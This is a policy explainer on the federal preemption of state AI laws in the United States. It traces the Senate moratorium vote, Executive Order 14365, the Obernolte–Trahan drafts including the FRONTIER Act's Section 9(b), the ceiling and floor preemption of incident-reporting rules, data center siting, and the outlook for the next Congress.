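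The Senate was considering the bill under budget rules that let a simple majority pass it but exclude provisions unrelated to federal money. Senate Republicans therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving broadband funds. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed to a five-year version, then backed out and moved to delete the whole provision. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

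That count exaggerates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. But the vote did show that supporters could not hold a Republican majority together for a long ban with nothing in return.

In the fall, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often attach proposals that would fail on their own. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 within ten days.

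### From the March framework to the FRONTIER Act

The order required Trump's advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, and the White House published its framework on March 20, 2026. The White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, which would have removed much of the states' authority over AI. It also told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals.

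Within three months Trump had become more open to federal oversight of the most advanced models. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that he signed an order asking some companies to give the government 30 days to review such models before release. This made possible a deal in which Congress would both preempt state regulation and regulate AI itself.

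Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed such a trade on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred state laws on AI development for three years. As quoted by The Daily Signal, the draft covered any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", but states could still have regulated what happened once a model was in use. For example, a state could not have told a company how to test a model before release, but it could have punished a landlord who used the model to discriminate.

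In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety information, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says the draft authorized $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which now gets $15 million. IAPP notes that fines under the draft could reach $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap them at $1 million to $3 million.

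Reports disagreed on whether the draft would have overridden the laws of California, New York and Illinois on advanced models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could. DLA Piper's conclusion is more convincing because those laws regulate how companies develop models, and Trahan's own office said the draft would "federalize" them.

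House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators asked Congress on June 16 to remove the preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans. LawAI also opposed the draft, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

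Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. The bill would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in California's law, and would place heavier requirements on larger companies.

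All of these companies would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a public safety plan and a yearly audit. The largest would have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

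Section 9(b) of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), its preemption clause, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own agencies' AI, and apply general laws to developers. The bar is much narrower than the June draft's, but it has no expiration date.

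The word "new" could be read in two ways. If it means "passed after this act", the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois would remain in force. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names those three laws as the clause's targets. The sponsors probably meant duties beyond those in the federal act, in which case a state could keep a rule that duplicated a federal one. A judge would start with the text and might give the summary little weight. Congress could avoid the problem by listing the laws it wants to displace.

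### One incident under a ceiling and a floor

Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that someone has stolen a copy of its most advanced model. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have 72 hours, until 9 a.m. on Thursday, to tell the Commerce Department. The deadline would be 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A state law requires developers to report any such theft to state officials within 24 hours, in this case by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If the developer reports to both governments on Wednesday, it meets the 72-hour federal deadline but violates the state law.

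Under ceiling preemption, the state cannot enforce its shorter deadline, so the developer has done nothing wrong. Under floor preemption, the developer has broken the state law even though it met the federal deadline. It could have obeyed both laws by sending the same report to both governments on Tuesday morning. Companies tend to dislike floors because a developer that operates nationwide will usually organize its work around the strictest state's deadline, so one legislature can in effect set the deadline for the whole country.

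Section 9(b) would probably work as a ceiling here. The state could argue that a shorter deadline only speeds up an existing obligation and so does not create a "new" one. A court would probably reject that argument, since the sponsors wanted uniform reporting, but the text does not rule it out.

Suppose instead that the state gives the developer five days but requires it to describe the theft on a public website. The federal report is faster but confidential. Hospitals and banks could use the public description to prepare for attacks by whoever has the stolen model, though other thieves might learn from it how to steal the next one.

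A ceiling displaces the state's rule because the rule concerns incident reporting, whether or not it is better than the federal one. Under a floor, the outcome depends on how Congress writes the law. If states may add any rule that a company can obey alongside the federal one, the website requirement stands. If they may add only rules that protect the public more, someone has to decide whether this one does.

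Congress can choose who decides whether federal law overrides a state law. A 1999 law on the privacy of bank customers' records lets stronger state protections stand and has a federal agency determine which ones are stronger. The FRONTIER Act doesn't name anyone to settle disputes about section 9, so they would reach a court when a developer sued the state or contested a fine. Courts in different regions could disagree, leaving developers with different rules in different places until the Supreme Court or Congress settled the matter.

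### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". A stolen model can harm people anywhere. Companies do not train a separate model for each state, so a rule that California imposes on training affects users in Ohio, who have no vote in California. The federal government also has expertise that no state can match. Its weapons laboratories can test whether a model would help someone build a nuclear bomb, using information that state officials are not allowed to see.

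The best reply is that developers of advanced models do not face much of a patchwork of state laws. Only three states have laws aimed at them, and IAPP found that the June draft's main requirements were "remarkably similar" to those in all three. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones resembling what companies already did had become law. For a large developer, the burden is mostly some duplicate paperwork.

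The patchwork of state laws is a bigger problem for ordinary businesses that use AI to hire people or approve loans, because many more states regulate those uses. But the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place. The bill would most help the companies for which the argument for national uniformity is weakest.

### The case for state rules

CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy", a common phrase meaning that one state can try a policy before the rest of the country risks it. States can also correct their mistakes quickly. Colorado replaced its AI act before the main duties took effect, while Congress has often left technology laws unchanged for decades.

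This matters more under a ceiling, because an outdated federal rule also stops states from passing a better one. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold, and its developer would not have to report incidents to the Commerce Department. States might not be able to require reports either, because the ban on state incident reporting appears to cover any AI model, not just the advanced ones covered by federal rules.

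Another gap could arise because Section 9 has no delayed start, while large developers would have up to a year after the act became law to publish their safety plans. Some of the groups whose reactions Capitol Releases collected wanted state laws to remain in force until the federal replacements were ready. Congress could close the gap by adding one sentence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, whereas California's law protects them in some cases when they do.

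Supporters of a national rule can reply that a state's experiment on AI development reaches beyond that state, unlike an experiment with its schools. The bill would also keep states involved in enforcement by letting their attorneys general receive the incident reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day.

But if the U.S. attorney general sued a developer first, no state could bring its own case over the same violations. If a state had sued first, its case would have to wait. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore protect it by filing a mild case and settling for very little. The Mississippi turbine case, in which the Justice Department tried to end a pollution lawsuit against xAI, suggests this worry is reasonable.

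### The exception for data centers

Congress could override state decisions about data centers. It has already done something similar for cell towers. Under a 1996 law, towns still decide where towers go, but they have to rule on applications within a reasonable time, explain a refusal in writing and avoid banning wireless service altogether. A similar law for data centers would end most open-ended construction moratoriums, but towns would keep their zoning boards.

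The administration has not asked Congress to override state laws on data center infrastructure. In section 8(b) of Executive Order 14365, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding lawful state AI laws on several subjects, including "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". ("Compute" means computing power.) The March framework also appears to leave data center zoning to the states.

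A "generally applicable" permitting reform is presumably one that speeds up permits for many kinds of construction, such as factories, power lines and data centers together. Trump's advisers could follow his instruction and still propose one that limits state environmental reviews. They could not single out data centers, and a general reform would have to override state rules on factories and pipelines too, which would draw much more opposition. Section 8(b) binds only the advisers, so Congress could go further.

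The two bills by Obernolte and Trahan would not help a developer that a county had rejected. The June draft included provisions on data centers' energy efficiency, according to DLA Piper, but its bar on state laws concerned the development of AI models. New York's pause applies to buildings that use at least 50 megawatts, regardless of what their computers are used for. A developer would have had a better argument against a state that banned only data centers used to train advanced models, since that ban would target AI development. The FRONTIER Act does not mention data centers, and none of its three areas concerns where companies build.

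The strict host, the imaginary state described earlier that welcomes data centers and regulates advanced models, is the kind of state Trump promised to work with, yet Congress might override its AI laws. The lenient refuser, the other imaginary state, which he would call foolish, might lose nothing under any of these plans, because it has no AI laws and could still refuse data centers.

Trump's own plan for Congress would not make a state accept a data center, which helps explain the tone of the November pledge. He can only promise riches to states that accept data centers and warn the others that they are being foolish. He might have written the same post even with more power, since he often flatters and insults governors he could pressure in other ways. But if he wanted to override the states on data centers, the obvious first step would be to ask Congress for that power, and he told his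 advisers not to ask.

He probably had political reasons. Several Republicans in Congress want more local control over data centers, and Republican governors have imposed or proposed pauses of their own. A federal override would also have made the federal government responsible for every unpopular data center just before an election.

Democrats' proposals for data centers would not override a state's refusal either. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from the office of Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, calls for federal policy to stop "subsidizing projects that externalize their costs onto communities and taxpayers". His July plan includes a Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act. The national moratorium on new AI data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March would override only the states that want to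 build them, which are the states Trump wants to help. It is the one prominent proposal under which federal law would decide where data centers can go.

### December 2026 and the next Congress

Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, expires, and its sponsors have to start again. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after the day it was introduced, when the House sent it to two committees.

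Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that offered a bigger trade. It would override state AI laws in exchange for letting the government block unsafe models and imposing a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Congress had not finished the annual defense bill by early December, so supporters of preemption had one last chance to attach it to a bill that was almost sure to pass. They seemed unlikely to succeed. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in the outgoing Congress, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. At least seven Democrats or independents would therefore have had to agree to preemption, and they could expect better terms if they waited a month for their side to take over the Senate.

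Trahan had already changed her terms on November 19, about two weeks after the election, when she proposed floor preemption, which lets states go further than federal rules. Four months earlier, she had sponsored a bill that would have stopped them from doing so in three areas. Massachusetts legislators who feared losing consumer protections had criticized her over the June draft, and after the election she no longer needed a Republican partner to get a bill through the House. Axios had predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, they would probably work from their own framework instead of her deal with Obernolte.

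But a Democratic bill will still need at least four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and will then face Trump's veto. He has little reason to sign a bill that sets a floor, because it would add federal duties for AI companies and leave in place the state laws he has complained about since 2025. Democrats have just as little reason to pass a ceiling with weak federal rules, since they could keep the state laws by doing nothing.

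A deal would probably have to resemble the FRONTIER Act, with strong federal duties for the biggest developers and preemption of state law only on the subjects those duties cover. Democrats might accept that if they decided state laws were too weak for the most dangerous models. Trump might accept it if the companies told him they preferred one strict rule to several mild ones. Smith and her coauthors expect that the midterms will leave the patchwork of state laws in place but could bring a federal standard.

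If Congress does nothing, the states keep their laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.
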